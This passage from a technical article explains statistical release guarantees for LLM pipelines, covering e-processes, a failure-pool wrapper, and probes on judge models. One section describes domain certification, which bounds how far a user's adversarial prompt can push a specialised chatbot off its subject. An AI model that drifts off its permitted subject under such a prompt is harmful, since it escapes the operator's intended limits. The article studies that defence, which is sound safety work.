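To prove it, suppose the gambler leaves on first reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars, or after $T$ steps if that never happens. Let $c$ be the probability of reaching $1/\alpha$. Those outcomes contribute at least $c/\alpha$ to the expected final wealth, and the others contribute at least zero. The expected final wealth is at most 1, so $c/\alpha \le 1$ and $c \le \alpha$. This holds for every $T$, so it also holds with no time limit. Applied to a single step, the argument is Markov's inequality. Ramdas and Wang (2024) describe Ville's inequality as the extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*.

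A wrapper that releases only when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore has a false-release rate of at most $\alpha$. The threshold is 10 for a 10% limit and 20 for a 5% limit. An operator can allow five more attempts after seeing the first ten, which the Bonferroni correction does not permit.

The threshold $1/\alpha$ is usually stricter than necessary when the loop is short, because the proof of Ville's inequality leaves out any wealth above $1/\alpha$ at the moment of crossing and any wealth left in runs that never cross. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact formula for a finite number of steps, which could justify a lower threshold. Computing that threshold would require more information about how the evidence behaves under the null hypothesis than a black-box wrapper usually has.

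### Turning p-values into factors of evidence

To build an e-process from p-values, the wrapper converts each one into a factor and multiplies the factors together. The conversion uses a calibrator, a decreasing function $f$ whose integral from 0 to 1 equals 1. One example is

$$f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}.$$

| p-value | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

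P-values below 0.25 increase the evidence, and those above 0.25 reduce it. Three p-values of 0.05 multiply the evidence by $2.236^3$, or about 11.2, which is enough for release at $\alpha = 0.10$ but not at $\alpha = 0.05$. A fourth would bring the total to 25, enough for both. A single step would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach the 10 required at $\alpha = 0.10$, so this method is stricter than the Bonferroni correction when all the evidence comes from one score. However, it can combine several moderate scores.

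The integral condition keeps the bets from being favourable under the null hypothesis. If the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is the integral of $f$, which is 1. Other valid p-values can tend to be larger than evenly spread ones but not smaller, and because $f$ is decreasing, larger p-values only lower the average.

The wrapper has to choose $f$ before it receives the p-value. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) lets the function change from step to step, provided that each choice depends only on earlier data.

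### Valid given everything that came before

For the product to be an e-process, each new factor must average at most 1 given what has already happened. The p-values therefore have to satisfy

$$P(p_t \le u \mid \text{everything before step } t,\; F = 0) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

"Everything" here means all the information the wrapper uses. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) explains that an e-process is valid relative to a particular body of information. If the wrapper also reads the candidate programs to choose its bets, the p-values must be valid given both the programs and the scores.

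Repeated attempts can break the guarantee even when each p-value is valid on average across infeasible tasks. Suppose the evaluator is lenient on one infeasible task in five. P-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 on those tasks, and between 0.2 and 1 on the rest. Across all infeasible tasks, each p-value is valid, with exactly 5% at or below 0.05. But if one attempt at a task gives a p-value below 0.2, the next attempt at that task is certain to give one below 0.2 as well.

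With the calibrator above, the evidence on a lenient task grows at every step and reaches 10 within ten steps more than 99.9% of the time. On the other tasks it can't get above about 3. The false-release rate is therefore about 20%, twice the 10% that the threshold should guarantee. The Bonferroni correction would still work here, with a false-release rate of about 8%, because it only needs each p-value to be valid on average. An e-process can combine moderate evidence, but it requires a stronger condition than validity on average.

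Exchangeability makes the p-values used in conformal selection valid on average over tasks, but it doesn't generally guarantee that they are valid on a task where the evaluator has already given three wrong answers high scores. Cho and Sun's failure-pool wrapper therefore relies on an assumption about the next score after every possible history.

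## What would likelihoods or model internals add?

An e-process can also be built without p-values, by multiplying likelihood ratios. This is the classical method, and it builds evidence faster when the likelihoods are known. In a release loop, though, "likelihood" can mean two things, and access to the model gives us only one of them.

### Token probabilities and score probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the product of these is the generator's likelihood, the probability of the whole output given the prompt. The sequential test instead needs the probability of each evaluator score, both on tasks the pipeline can solve and on tasks it can't. For task 74, the sequential test depends on how often a wrong program passes 29 of the 30 visible tests. That frequency would still be unknown even if the provider returned the log-probability of every token.

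Token probabilities are also an uneven guide to correctness. A high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). A final answer can be very likely simply because it follows from faulty reasoning earlier in the output (*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 2026). *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that, with the model and sampling method fixed, more probable answers are often more likely to be right across the questions of one dataset. The link was inconsistent among different answers to the same question, and a release loop has to choose among such answers.

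### The likelihood-ratio evidence process

Let $q_1(S_j \mid H_{j-1})$ be the probability of the score at step $j$ on a feasible task, given the history so far, and $q_0(S_j \mid H_{j-1})$ the same probability on an infeasible task. Cho and Sun write the evidence after $t$ steps as

$$E_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t} \frac{q_1(S_j \mid H_{j-1})}{q_0(S_j \mid H_{j-1})}.$$

Suppose the evaluator only passes or fails a candidate. Right answers pass with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.3, whatever happened earlier. To keep the example simple, every candidate on a feasible task is right. A pass multiplies the evidence by $0.9/0.3 = 3$, and a fail multiplies it by $0.1/0.7 = 1/7$. On an infeasible task the average factor is

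$$0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{7} = 1,$$

so the evidence is an e-process. For a false-release limit of 10% it has to reach 10. Three passes in a row bring it to 27. If one of the first three candidates fails, the loop needs four passes in all, which give $81/7$, or about 11.6. Within ten steps, this wrapper releases on 97% of feasible tasks and 4.7% of infeasible ones.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, relies on the same property of likelihood ratios, as *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) explains. If the probabilities are right, the ratio is also optimal in the sense that no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm when the null hypothesis is false. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to detect failing runs, estimating the ratio from labelled runs.

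### When the score probabilities are wrong

Suppose the team measured the 0.3 on first attempts. After several rounds of feedback from the same tests, wrong programs pass with probability 0.6. The average factor on an infeasible task is now

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 1.86.$$

The evidence is no longer an e-process, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. The wrapper releases on 44% of infeasible tasks within ten steps, although its nominal limit is 10%.

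An error in $q_1$, the score distribution for right answers, matters less than an error in $q_0$ because the guarantee depends only on $q_0$. For any choice of $q_1$, the average factor on an infeasible task is the sum of $q_0 \times q_1/q_0$ over the possible scores, which is 1. If right answers pass with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the wrapper releases on only 44% of feasible tasks, but its false-release rate stays at 4.7%.

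A cautious team could set $q_0$ to the worst case it considers possible. If it assumes that wrong answers pass with probability 0.6, a pass multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and a fail by 1/4. The average factor is at most 1 if the true pass probability is 0.6 or lower. But the loop then needs six passes in a row to release within ten steps.

| Assumed pass rate of wrong answers | Release on feasible tasks | False release if wrong answers pass 30% of the time | False release if they pass 60% of the time |
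|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 4.7% | 44% |
| 60% | 53% | 0.07% | 4.7% |

*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) turns this precaution into a general method. Its test stays valid if the true distribution under the null hypothesis is within a chosen total variation distance of the assumed one, even if the deviation changes with the history. The team still has to choose that distance, and an underestimate can make errors much more likely. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that, in a related test with a fixed number of observations, assuming a margin only slightly too small can push one of the two error rates towards 100%.

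More access to the generator doesn't reveal $q_0$. A team could estimate the distribution of the next score on this task by returning to the same point in a run, generating a thousand alternatives for the next candidate and scoring them all. But the team doesn't know whether the task is feasible, so it can't tell whether it has estimated $q_0$ or $q_1$. Having the weights would make the experiment easier to run but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

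### Domain certification

Token probabilities can support a guarantee about which outputs a system produces. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) want to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject even when a user writes a prompt designed to draw it off topic, such as one asking a health-advice bot for help with tax fraud.

The method, VALID, uses a capable general model $L$ and a small guide model $G$ trained only on text from the permitted subject. For a prompt $x$, it works as follows:

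1. Sample an answer $y$ from $L$, and let $N_y$ be its length in tokens.
2. Release $y$ if $\log_2 \dfrac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le k N_y$, where $k$ is a threshold fixed in advance.
3. Otherwise try again, and abstain after $T$ rejected answers.

Here $L(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the large model gives to the answer, and $G(y)$ is the probability that the guide gives to the same text without seeing the prompt. For every prompt and every answer, the probability that the system outputs $y$ is at most

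$$2^{kN_y} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

If the rule rejects $y$, an attempt can't output it. If the rule accepts $y$, the large model's probability for it was at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$, so one attempt outputs $y$ with at most that probability. Over $T$ attempts, the chance is at most $T$ times that bound. The bound doesn't depend on the user's prompt $x$, so no prompt can raise it.

With $k = 2$, the rule accepts an answer if the large model's probability per token is at most four times the guide's. Suppose the large model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token 0.05, the ratio is 2 and the rule accepts the answer. If the answer is off-topic and the guide gives each token only 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the rule rejects it. Another prompt might lower the large model's probability for the off-topic answer to 0.04 per token, and the rule would then accept it,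 but a 20-token answer would have a probability of only $0.04^{20}$, or about $10^{-28}$.

For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as $L$ and a 184-million-parameter guide. They set $k$ so that the bound was at most $\varepsilon$ for every answer in a test set of off-topic answers. They counted a question from the PubMedQA benchmark as a success if $L$ chose the right option and the acceptance rule accepted the reference answer. The success rate was 73.4% with no restriction, 66.7% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$.

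Each of these bounds applies to one exact text. If a forbidden answer can be worded in ten billion ways, a bound of $10^{-10}$ on each wording only bounds their total probability by 1. Emde and colleagues note that summing over all forbidden answers is intractable, so they certify a finite collection of them.

The guarantee doesn't cover correctness. The guide may give a high probability to a false statement in ordinary medical language, and the small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It also doesn't take the question into account, so the rule might accept "Once a year", a reasonable answer about tax reports, as an answer to "How often should I shower?" The benchmark therefore had to check the chosen option separately.

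*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) also uses output probabilities, but from several models at once. Its algorithm either returns an output or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which those are. It requires overlap in what the safe models would produce. If all of them make the same factual mistake, the algorithm can return it.

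### Early stopping based on written reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, even when the question has no answer. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops rules for stopping this reasoning early. The rules rely on phrases in the written reasoning, such as "impossible to determine". Cho and Sun describe the approach as relying on white-box access to internal markers, but it needs no activations or token probabilities and works with a closed model as long as the provider shows the reasoning text.

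Xie and colleagues identified 102 phrases that signal uncertainty by comparing reasoning about answerable school mathematics problems with reasoning about copies that lacked necessary information. Their rule with an exact guarantee computes the number of these phrases per token so far, every 250 tokens. For each of $n$ answerable calibration questions, they record the highest value in the whole reasoning text. The threshold is one of these maxima, chosen by rank as in Mouzouni's certificate. With 99 questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, it is the 95th smallest.

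If the new question is answerable and exchangeable with the calibration questions, its maximum exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. Because the calibration uses the maximum over the whole text, the rule can check as often as it did during calibration without weakening the guarantee.

This bounds the chance of stopping when the model should continue. A release guarantee has to bound the chance of the opposite mistake, accepting an answer when the pipeline should abstain. Xie and colleagues measured how often their rule stopped on unanswerable questions, but they don't guarantee a minimum rate. If the model writes confidently about a question with missing information, the rule has no signal to detect.

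They also applied the same calibration to two signals based on token probabilities: a confidence score called DEER and the entropy of the model's possible answers. The table shows how often each signal stopped the model, averaged over 12 models. Each cell gives the rate for answerable questions first, then the rate for unanswerable ones. The calibration questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is also the source of the GSM-MC problems.

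| Signal | GSM-MC | MiP | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty phrases | 5.4% / 71% | 3.2% / 73% | 2.6% / 75% |
| DEER confidence | 5.1% / 37% | 16.7% / 62% | 20.2% / 53% |
| Answer entropy | 4.8% / 45% | 19.4% / 55% | 2.6% / 15% |

All three signals wrongly stopped about 5% of the time on GSM-MC. On the other benchmarks, where exchangeability fails, the signals based on token probabilities sometimes wrongly stopped three or four times as often. A probe of the model's hidden activations did even worse. For Qwen3-14B, it stopped on 6% of answerable questions in GSM-MC but about 40% in both MiP and MMLU. The phrase rule stayed at about 6% or lower on all three benchmarks. MiP has only 52 answerable problems, but MMLU shows the same pattern.

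### Validity or more releases?

The calibration methods above accept any score. Their guarantees come from labels and an assumption that connects old cases to new ones, and they still need both when the score comes from inside the model. A more informative score lets the wrapper release more answers at the same error limit.

Internals don't remove the need for labels either. The company with the travel-policy assistant could record every activation in both of its models, but the activations would be identical whether all 800 released answers were right or all were wrong. The models learned from the old policy, and replacing it doesn't change their weights. Domain certification avoids this problem because its claim is about how often the model produces a text, which token probabilities determine.

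Internals can raise the ceiling on useful releases. In Cho and Sun's separation limit, that ceiling depends on the total variation distance between the distributions of the wrapper's observations on feasible and infeasible tasks, and adding observations can't reduce that distance. If adding activations raises the distance from 0.30 to 0.50, the ceiling at a 10% false-release rate rises from 40% to 60%. A team still needs labelled data to find a rule that comes close to the new ceiling. Cho and Sun's entropy baseline, for instance, used token probabilities and still made false releases.

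Balaji measured the benefit by running different scores through the same certificate. When the target was the model's own error rate, the probe released two to three times as many answers as the "readable" signals, whose features a person can interpret. Most of the readable signals also need access beyond the output. The table gives the average share of answers released across seven models, counting trials without a certificate as zero.

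| Signal | Access needed | Target: the model's own error rate | Target: three-quarters of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface: meaning of the written steps | Text only | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Confidence: statistics of token probabilities | Token probabilities | 20% | 3.9% |
| J-lens: hidden states decoded into words | Internals | 10% | 1.2% |
| Probe: hidden states used directly | Internals | 33% | 10% |

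Confidence beat J-lens, so deeper access didn't always help. Balaji also tried to reconstruct the probe's score from 119 readable features. The reconstruction ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 63% of the time, compared with 75% for the probe. So those features lacked some of the probe's information, or at least a linear formula couldn't recover it.

The gap between the top and bottom rows probably overstates what a black-box team would lose. Surface is a single text-based score that doesn't use repeated samples, visible tests or a separate judge. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that strong results from hidden states don't establish added value until researchers compare them with a baseline that combines several output signals.

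### Looking inside the evaluator

A team that rents a closed generator may still run an open-weight judge, and can then use the judge's internals. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) compared the probability that a judge gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct with a probe trained on the judge's activations at that point. They call the "yes" probability black-box, but it requires token probabilities, so it counts as grey-box here.

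The comparison used three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems, with each model judging its own answers. A reviewer checked the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, and the system released the rest. The probe caught a larger share of the errors than the "yes" probability did in all six combinations of model and problem set, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 12B on school mathematics, where the probe caught 49% of the errors and the "yes" probability caught 26%. In that case, the error rate among released answers was 3.3% with the probe and 4.7% with the "yes" probability, down from 6.1% before review.

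Some of the gains are small because the review budget was small. Llama 3.1 8B got 49% of the harder problems wrong, so checking 5% of its answers could catch at most about 10% of the errors. The probe reached that maximum, and the "yes" probability caught 8%.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the "yes" probability used none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would train a classifier on output signals with the same labels. The benefit of probing also depends on the task. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 64 open-weight judges and found that probes clearly beat the judges' own verdicts on pairs of answers designed to mislead the judges. On tasks with a scoring rubric and no misleading features, the advantage largely disappeared.

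Gulati and Wunder describe their probe as an audit tool, "not a correctness guarantee". When they trained it on one set of problems and used it on the other, it ranked answers less accurately in all six cases, and in five of them the untrained "yes" probability did better. The numerical precision of the model's weights and the limit on answer length changed along with the problems, so the cause of the drop is unclear. They recommend checking the probe on labelled answers from a new setting before using it there, and using the "yes" probability instead if there are no such labels.

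## How does a pool of known failures become a release rule?

Cho and Sun's wrapper needs a limit on how often the evaluator gives high scores on tasks the pipeline can't solve. It gets this limit from the pipeline's past mistakes, since neither token probabilities nor model internals supply one. The wrapper compares each new score with the scores of the most convincing wrong answers on record, and releases an answer only when enough favourable comparisons have built up.

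### Building the pool

Before deployment, the team does the following:

1. Run the pipeline on a set of calibration tasks and score every candidate with the usual evaluator.
2. Apply the stronger check to every candidate and keep the scores of the wrong ones.
3. Discard the lower scores. The remaining $n$ scores, $R_1, \dots, R_n$, are the failure pool.

In the coding study, Cho and Sun kept the top 55% of the 309 failure scores, which left the pool of 170. Of these, 24 were perfect, and the reported p-values imply that another 12 were 29 out of 30.

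### From scores to evidence

During deployment, the evidence starts at $E_0 = 1$. After each new score $S_t$, the wrapper works out what share of the pool scored at least as high:

$$p_t = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R_i \ge S_t\}}{n + 1}.$$

The wrapper applies a decreasing function $f$ to $p_t$ and multiplies the evidence by the result, so $E_t = E_{t-1} \times f(p_t)$. If $E_t \ge 1/\alpha$, it releases the current candidate. Otherwise the loop continues, and the wrapper abstains if it reaches the last step without a release.

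In the coding study, a perfect score has a p-value of $25/171$, or about 0.146, and a larger pool would barely change this. With ten times as many failures and the same share of perfect scores, the p-value would be $241/1701$, or about 0.142. The limit comes from the evaluator, whose 30 visible tests let too many wrong programs through for a single perfect score to be strong evidence.

Cho and Sun use a power function with a cap. Their reported figures match

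$$f(p) = 0.406 \times \min(p^{-0.7}, 10).$$

| Visible score | Pool scores at least as high | $p_t$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 out of 30 | 24 | 0.146 | 1.559 |
| 29 out of 30 | 36 | 0.216 | 1.185 |
| 26 out of 30 | 50 | 0.298 | 0.947 |
| Below the whole pool | 170 | 1 | 0.406 |

The evidence grows when $p_t$ is below about 0.28 and shrinks otherwise. Each score can multiply the evidence by at most 1.559, so even if every score is perfect, a release takes at least four scores at $\alpha = 0.20$, six at 0.10 and seven at 0.05.

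### Task 598 step by step

Task 598 is to check whether a number is an Armstrong number, meaning that it equals the sum of its digits, each raised to the power of the number of digits. For example, $153 = 1^3 + 5^3 + 3^3$. The prompt explains only the three-digit case. A program that always cubes the digits would wrongly reject 1634, which equals $1^4 + 6^4 + 3^4 + 4^4$.

The generator's first program was wrong but passed 26 of the 30 visible tests. Every later program was correct.

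| Step | Visible score | Correct | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | No | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 30 | Yes | 1.559 | 1.476 |
| 3 | 30 | Yes | 1.559 | 2.302 |
| 4 | 30 | Yes | 1.559 | 3.591 |
| 5 | 30 | Yes | 1.559 | 5.599 |
| 6 | 30 | Yes | 1.559 | 8.732 |
| 7 | 30 | Yes | 1.559 | 13.617 |

At $\alpha = 0.10$ the evidence has to reach 10, so the wrapper released the program from step 7, five steps after the first correct one. It would have released a program at step 5 with $\alpha = 0.20$ and at step 8 with $\alpha = 0.05$. The entropy rule released the wrong program at step 1, and the Stability rule released a correct one at step 3.

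### How many failures to keep

A pool that includes every failure is unsafe, because most wrong programs get low scores and make a mediocre score look rare among failures. If the pool includes only the highest-scoring failures, even a perfect score looks ordinary. Cho and Sun used a separate set of tasks, ten of them infeasible, to choose between pools. They computed p-values for the 88 programs that ran on those ten tasks. If a pool is safe, at most 20% of these p-values should be 0.20 or lower, and likewise for other cutoffs.

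| Pool | Size | $p_t$ for a perfect score | Perfect scores needed at $\alpha = 0.10$ | Infeasible steps with $p_t \le 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 309 | 0.081 | 3 | 42% |
| Top 65% | 207 | 0.120 | 4 | 22% |
| Top 55% | 170 | 0.146 | 6 | 11% |
| Top 35% | 127 | 0.195 | 10 | 11% |

The top 55% was the largest of these pools to pass the check. With the top 35%, the wrapper would release only after ten perfect scores in ten steps. The check is rough because it uses only ten tasks and averages over all their steps, while the guarantee needs a condition that holds after every possible history.

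### The dominance assumption

That condition is the dominance assumption. For every step $t$ and every score $s$,

$$P(S_t \ge s \mid H_{t-1}, R_1, \dots, R_n, F = 0) \le \frac{\#\{i : R_i \ge s\}}{n}.$$

On an infeasible task, the next score must be no more likely to be high than a score drawn at random from the pool, whatever has happened so far. In the coding study, the next program must have at most a $24/170$ (14.1%) chance of passing all 30 visible tests and at most a $36/170$ (21.2%) chance of passing at least 29. These limits must hold even after several high scores in a row, which is a strong assumption because the generator may submit the same mistake again.

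The assumption makes $p_t$ a valid p-value at every step. Take any cutoff $u$ below 1, and let $k$ be the largest whole number for which $(1+k)/(n+1) \le u$. (If there is none, $p_t$ can't be that small.) If $p_t \le u$, at most $k$ pool scores are as high as $S_t$, so $S_t$ must be above the $(k+1)$-th highest pool score. At most $k$ of the $n$ pool scores are above that one, so by the dominance assumption this happens with probability at most $k/n$. And since $k \le (n+1)u - 1$,

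$$\frac{k}{n} \le u - \frac{1-u}{n} \le u.$$

The argument conditions on the whole history, so it gives the strong form of validity that multiplying evidence requires.

### What the theorems guarantee

The rest of the false-release guarantee follows from standard results. Cho and Sun's $f$ meets the integral condition for calibrators, which *E-values* (2019) proves to be both necessary and sufficient. The evidence is therefore an e-process on infeasible tasks, and Ville's inequality gives

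$$P(D = 1 \mid F = 0) \le \alpha.$$

A second theorem covers small violations of the assumption. Suppose the distribution of $p_t$ on infeasible tasks is always within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of one under which $f$ averages at most 1. If no factor exceeds $M$, the probability of a false release within $T$ steps is at most $\alpha(1 + M\varepsilon)^T$. In the coding study $M$ is 1.559, so a distance of 0.05 raises a 10% limit to 21% over ten steps and to 95% over thirty. Cho and Sun illustrate the theorem with $M = 1$, which makes the inflation look milder, but a wrapper could never release anything if its factors never exceeded 1.

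A third theorem concerns feasible tasks. Let

$$Z_t = \log f(p_t) - \log f(1)$$

be the amount by which a score beats the worst possible score, on a log scale. The evidence at step $T$ is at least $1/\alpha$ exactly when the $Z_t$ add up to at least

$$A = \log(1/\alpha) - T \log f(1).$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$ and ten steps, $A$ is 11.32, and a perfect score contributes 1.35. Now suppose that on feasible tasks the expected contributions from correct candidates, each calculated given the history before that step, always add up to at least $B$. If $B > A$, then

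$$P(\text{release by step } T \mid F = 1) \ge 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{2(B - A)^2}{T Z_{\max}^2}\right),$$

where $Z_{\max}$ is the largest contribution one step could make with a pool of this size.

The bound is too loose to predict release rates. If every candidate on every feasible task were correct and had a perfect score, the wrapper would always release at step 6, yet the theorem guarantees only a 16% release rate. In the study, correct candidates contributed 11.23 on average over ten steps, slightly less than 11.32, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, yet the wrapper released on 77% of feasible tasks. The theorem does show that release becomes easier when correct candidates appear more often or when scores separate them better from the pool.

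### In what sense is this black-box?

During deployment, the wrapper uses only the evaluator's scores, not token probabilities. It does not need a model of how scores are distributed on feasible or infeasible tasks. Unlike conformal selection, it also does not require new scores to be exchangeable with the pool. The dominance assumption replaces both requirements. Because this assumption is one-sided, scores on infeasible tasks can follow any pattern as long as high scores are rare enough.

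The wrapper still needs labelled failures from the same pipeline, and these are scarce when the pipeline is accurate. If 1% of its outputs were wrong, a team would have to run the stronger check on about 31,000 outputs to find 309 failures. The pool can also include wrong programs from tasks the generator eventually solved, while the dominance assumption concerns only tasks it can't solve. The procedure doesn't ensure that the two kinds of failure get similar scores.

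### Results on short Python problems

Cho and Sun compared the wrapper with the Stability rule, a one-step rule, and an entropy rule on the 178 held-out tasks. The one-step rule uses the same pool but releases as soon as a single $p_t$ is at most $\alpha$. The entropy rule releases when the model's average token entropy is no higher than its average on correct calibration programs.

| Rule | False releases (30 infeasible tasks) | Releases (148 feasible tasks) | Wrong releases on feasible tasks | Average release step on feasible tasks |
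|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper, $\alpha = 0.20$ | 1 (3.3%) | 119 (80%) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Wrapper, $\alpha = 0.10$ | 0 | 114 (77%) | 0 | 6.3 |
| Wrapper, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0 | 110 (74%) | 1 | 7.2 |
| One-step, $\alpha = 0.20$ | 2 (6.7%) | 147 (99%) | 4 | 1.4 |
| One-step, $\alpha = 0.10$ or 0.05 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Entropy | 23 (76.7%) | 116 (78%) | 14 | 2.0 |
| Stability | 7 (23.3%) | 138 (93%) | 4 | 2.5 |

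The wrapper stayed within its limits, but 30 infeasible tasks are too few to confirm the 5% limit. Even with no false releases, the true rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, which only just supports the 10% limit.

The strictest setting produced the wrapper's only wrong release on a feasible task. Evidence that reaches 20 must already have reached 10, where the wrapper with $\alpha = 0.10$ had released a correct program for the same task. The generator then went back to a wrong program, which the strictest setting released. A stricter $\alpha$ reduces false releases on infeasible tasks, but it also delays the release to a later candidate, which may be worse.

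The one-step rule is the most informative comparison. At $\alpha = 0.20$ it amounts to releasing the first program that passes every visible test. It answered 33 more feasible tasks than the wrapper at $\alpha = 0.10$, about five steps sooner, and 6 of its 149 releases were wrong (4.0%). Many teams might prefer that result, but its guarantee is much weaker. If the chance of a perfect score on an infeasible task can be up to 14.1% at each step, the chance of at least one in ten steps can be as high as 78%.

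### The cost of waiting

On feasible tasks the generator's first program was usually correct, so most of the wrapper's waiting did not improve the answer. Cho and Sun's figures imply that in at least half of the 114 runs released at $\alpha = 0.10$, all ten programs were correct and had perfect visible scores. On those tasks the user would have received the sixth correct program instead of the first, after six times as many generations.

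Part of this delay is avoidable if the dominance assumption holds. In the riskiest case it allows, every score on an infeasible task is an independent draw from the pool, and the evidence would reach 10 within ten steps less than 0.5% of the time, far below the permitted 10%. Ties cause some of this gap, because all 24 perfect failures get the same fairly large p-value. Ville's inequality widens it further because it covers runs of any length.

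If runs are capped at ten steps, a team could count perfect scores instead. Under the same assumption, the chance of four or more perfect scores on an infeasible task is at most 4.1%. Releasing at the fourth would meet even a 5% limit, for which the wrapper needs at least seven. Unlike counting, the wrapper also uses scores slightly below perfect and lets the operator extend a run without weakening the guarantee.

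### Fewer tests and bolder bets

Cho and Sun varied the number of visible tests and the exponent in $f$, which is 0.7 in the main study. A larger exponent is a bolder bet, because it rewards small p-values more and penalises large ones more. These are the results at $\alpha = 0.10$:

| Visible tests | Exponent | False-release rate | Release rate on feasible tasks | Average release step on feasible tasks |
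|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0% | 65% | 9.0 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0% | 77% | 6.3 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0% | 68% | 8.0 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 3% | 82% | 4.4 |

A perfect score is weaker evidence when there are fewer visible tests, because more wrong programs get one. With ten tests, the wrapper could release at $\alpha = 0.20$, but it released on feasible tasks only at the last step, and its false-release rate was 9%.

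The theorem allows any exponent that the team fixes in advance, so the one false release at 0.9 doesn't breach the 10% limit. At 0.9, about 2% of releases on feasible tasks were also wrong. An exponent of 0.3 was too conservative to allow any releases, because even ten perfect scores left the evidence below 10.

### Later tests with newer models

Results from a small 2024 model on short Python problems don't describe current frontier systems, which make different mistakes and work on much longer tasks.

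Cho and Sun later studied newer models with a different method in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026). They had gpt-5.4-mini answer questions about financial reports and gpt-6-luna score the answers, for ten rounds per question. The method chooses a score threshold and a limit on attempts using expert verdicts on answers that pass the evaluator, and it bounds the release error rate at 5%. The experiment used corrected benchmark answers in place of experts.

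The study also tested rules that require repeated high scores. Requiring five scores in a row of at least 0.95 released answers to 77% of held-out questions, but 5.7% of those answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row released answers to only 1.3% of questions. Releasing at the first perfect score did better. It released answers to 25% of questions, and 1.2% of those answers were wrong, although the method needed about 5,000 verdicts to approve that rule reliably.

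This matters for the failure pool because that wrapper also depends on repeated high scores. The cap in $f$ lets one score multiply the evidence by at most 4.06, so at $\alpha = 0.20$ or below, even a far better evaluator would have to give at least two high scores before release. The study of the financial workflow didn't include the wrapper, so we don't know how often it would release there. Hegazy and colleagues, who use labelled runs, and Wu and colleagues, who estimate how often the evaluator and the repairs go wrong, didn't include it either.

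## Does the failure-pool guarantee hold when a workflow repeats its mistakes?

The proof of the false-release guarantee is sound, so the guarantee holds if its dominance assumption does. A generator that keeps submitting the same mistake would break that assumption. Cho and Sun don't test the assumption on whole runs, but they publish enough figures for others to do so. The calculations below use those figures and, except where credited to Cho and Sun, are not in their paper.

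### Ten high scores in a row

On task 74, all ten programs were wrong and each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Dominance allows a score that high with probability at most 36/170, or 21.2%, at each step, whatever happened earlier, so the limits for the ten steps multiply:

$$\left(\frac{36}{170}\right)^{10} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-7}.$$

This is about 2 in 10 million. Cho and Sun chose task 74 as an illustration, so a fairer figure is the chance that any of their 30 infeasible tasks would produce such a run. That is at most 30 times as large, or about 5 in a million, which is too small for bad luck to be a plausible explanation, so the assumption almost certainly fails here.

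The pipeline might have solved task 74 on another run. The task would then be feasible, so neither dominance nor the false-release guarantee would apply to it. Task 74 would not violate dominance, but the user would have no protection against the ten wrong programs.

Each score of 29 multiplies the evidence by 1.185, which brings it to 5.47 at step 10. Cho and Sun present this run as a safe abstention, because at $\alpha = 0.10$ the evidence has to reach 10. At the same rate of growth, it would have passed 10 at step 14, so only the ten-step limit prevented the release.

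At $\alpha = 0.20$ the evidence has to reach 5, and on task 74 it does so at step 10. The study reports exactly one false release at that setting, also at step 10, so that release must be task 74. The same task explains the false release that appeared when Cho and Sun raised the exponent in $f$ to 0.9. With that exponent, a constant score of 29 takes the evidence past 10 at step 9, the step they report.

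The program released at $\alpha = 0.20$ had failed a visible test that the reference solution passes, so the evaluator had already shown it to be wrong. The wrapper does not use this fact, only the score's rank in the pool.

Wrong programs with perfect scores are even more dangerous, because one that kept its perfect score would reach 10 at step 6, the same step as a correct program.

### How common is repetition?

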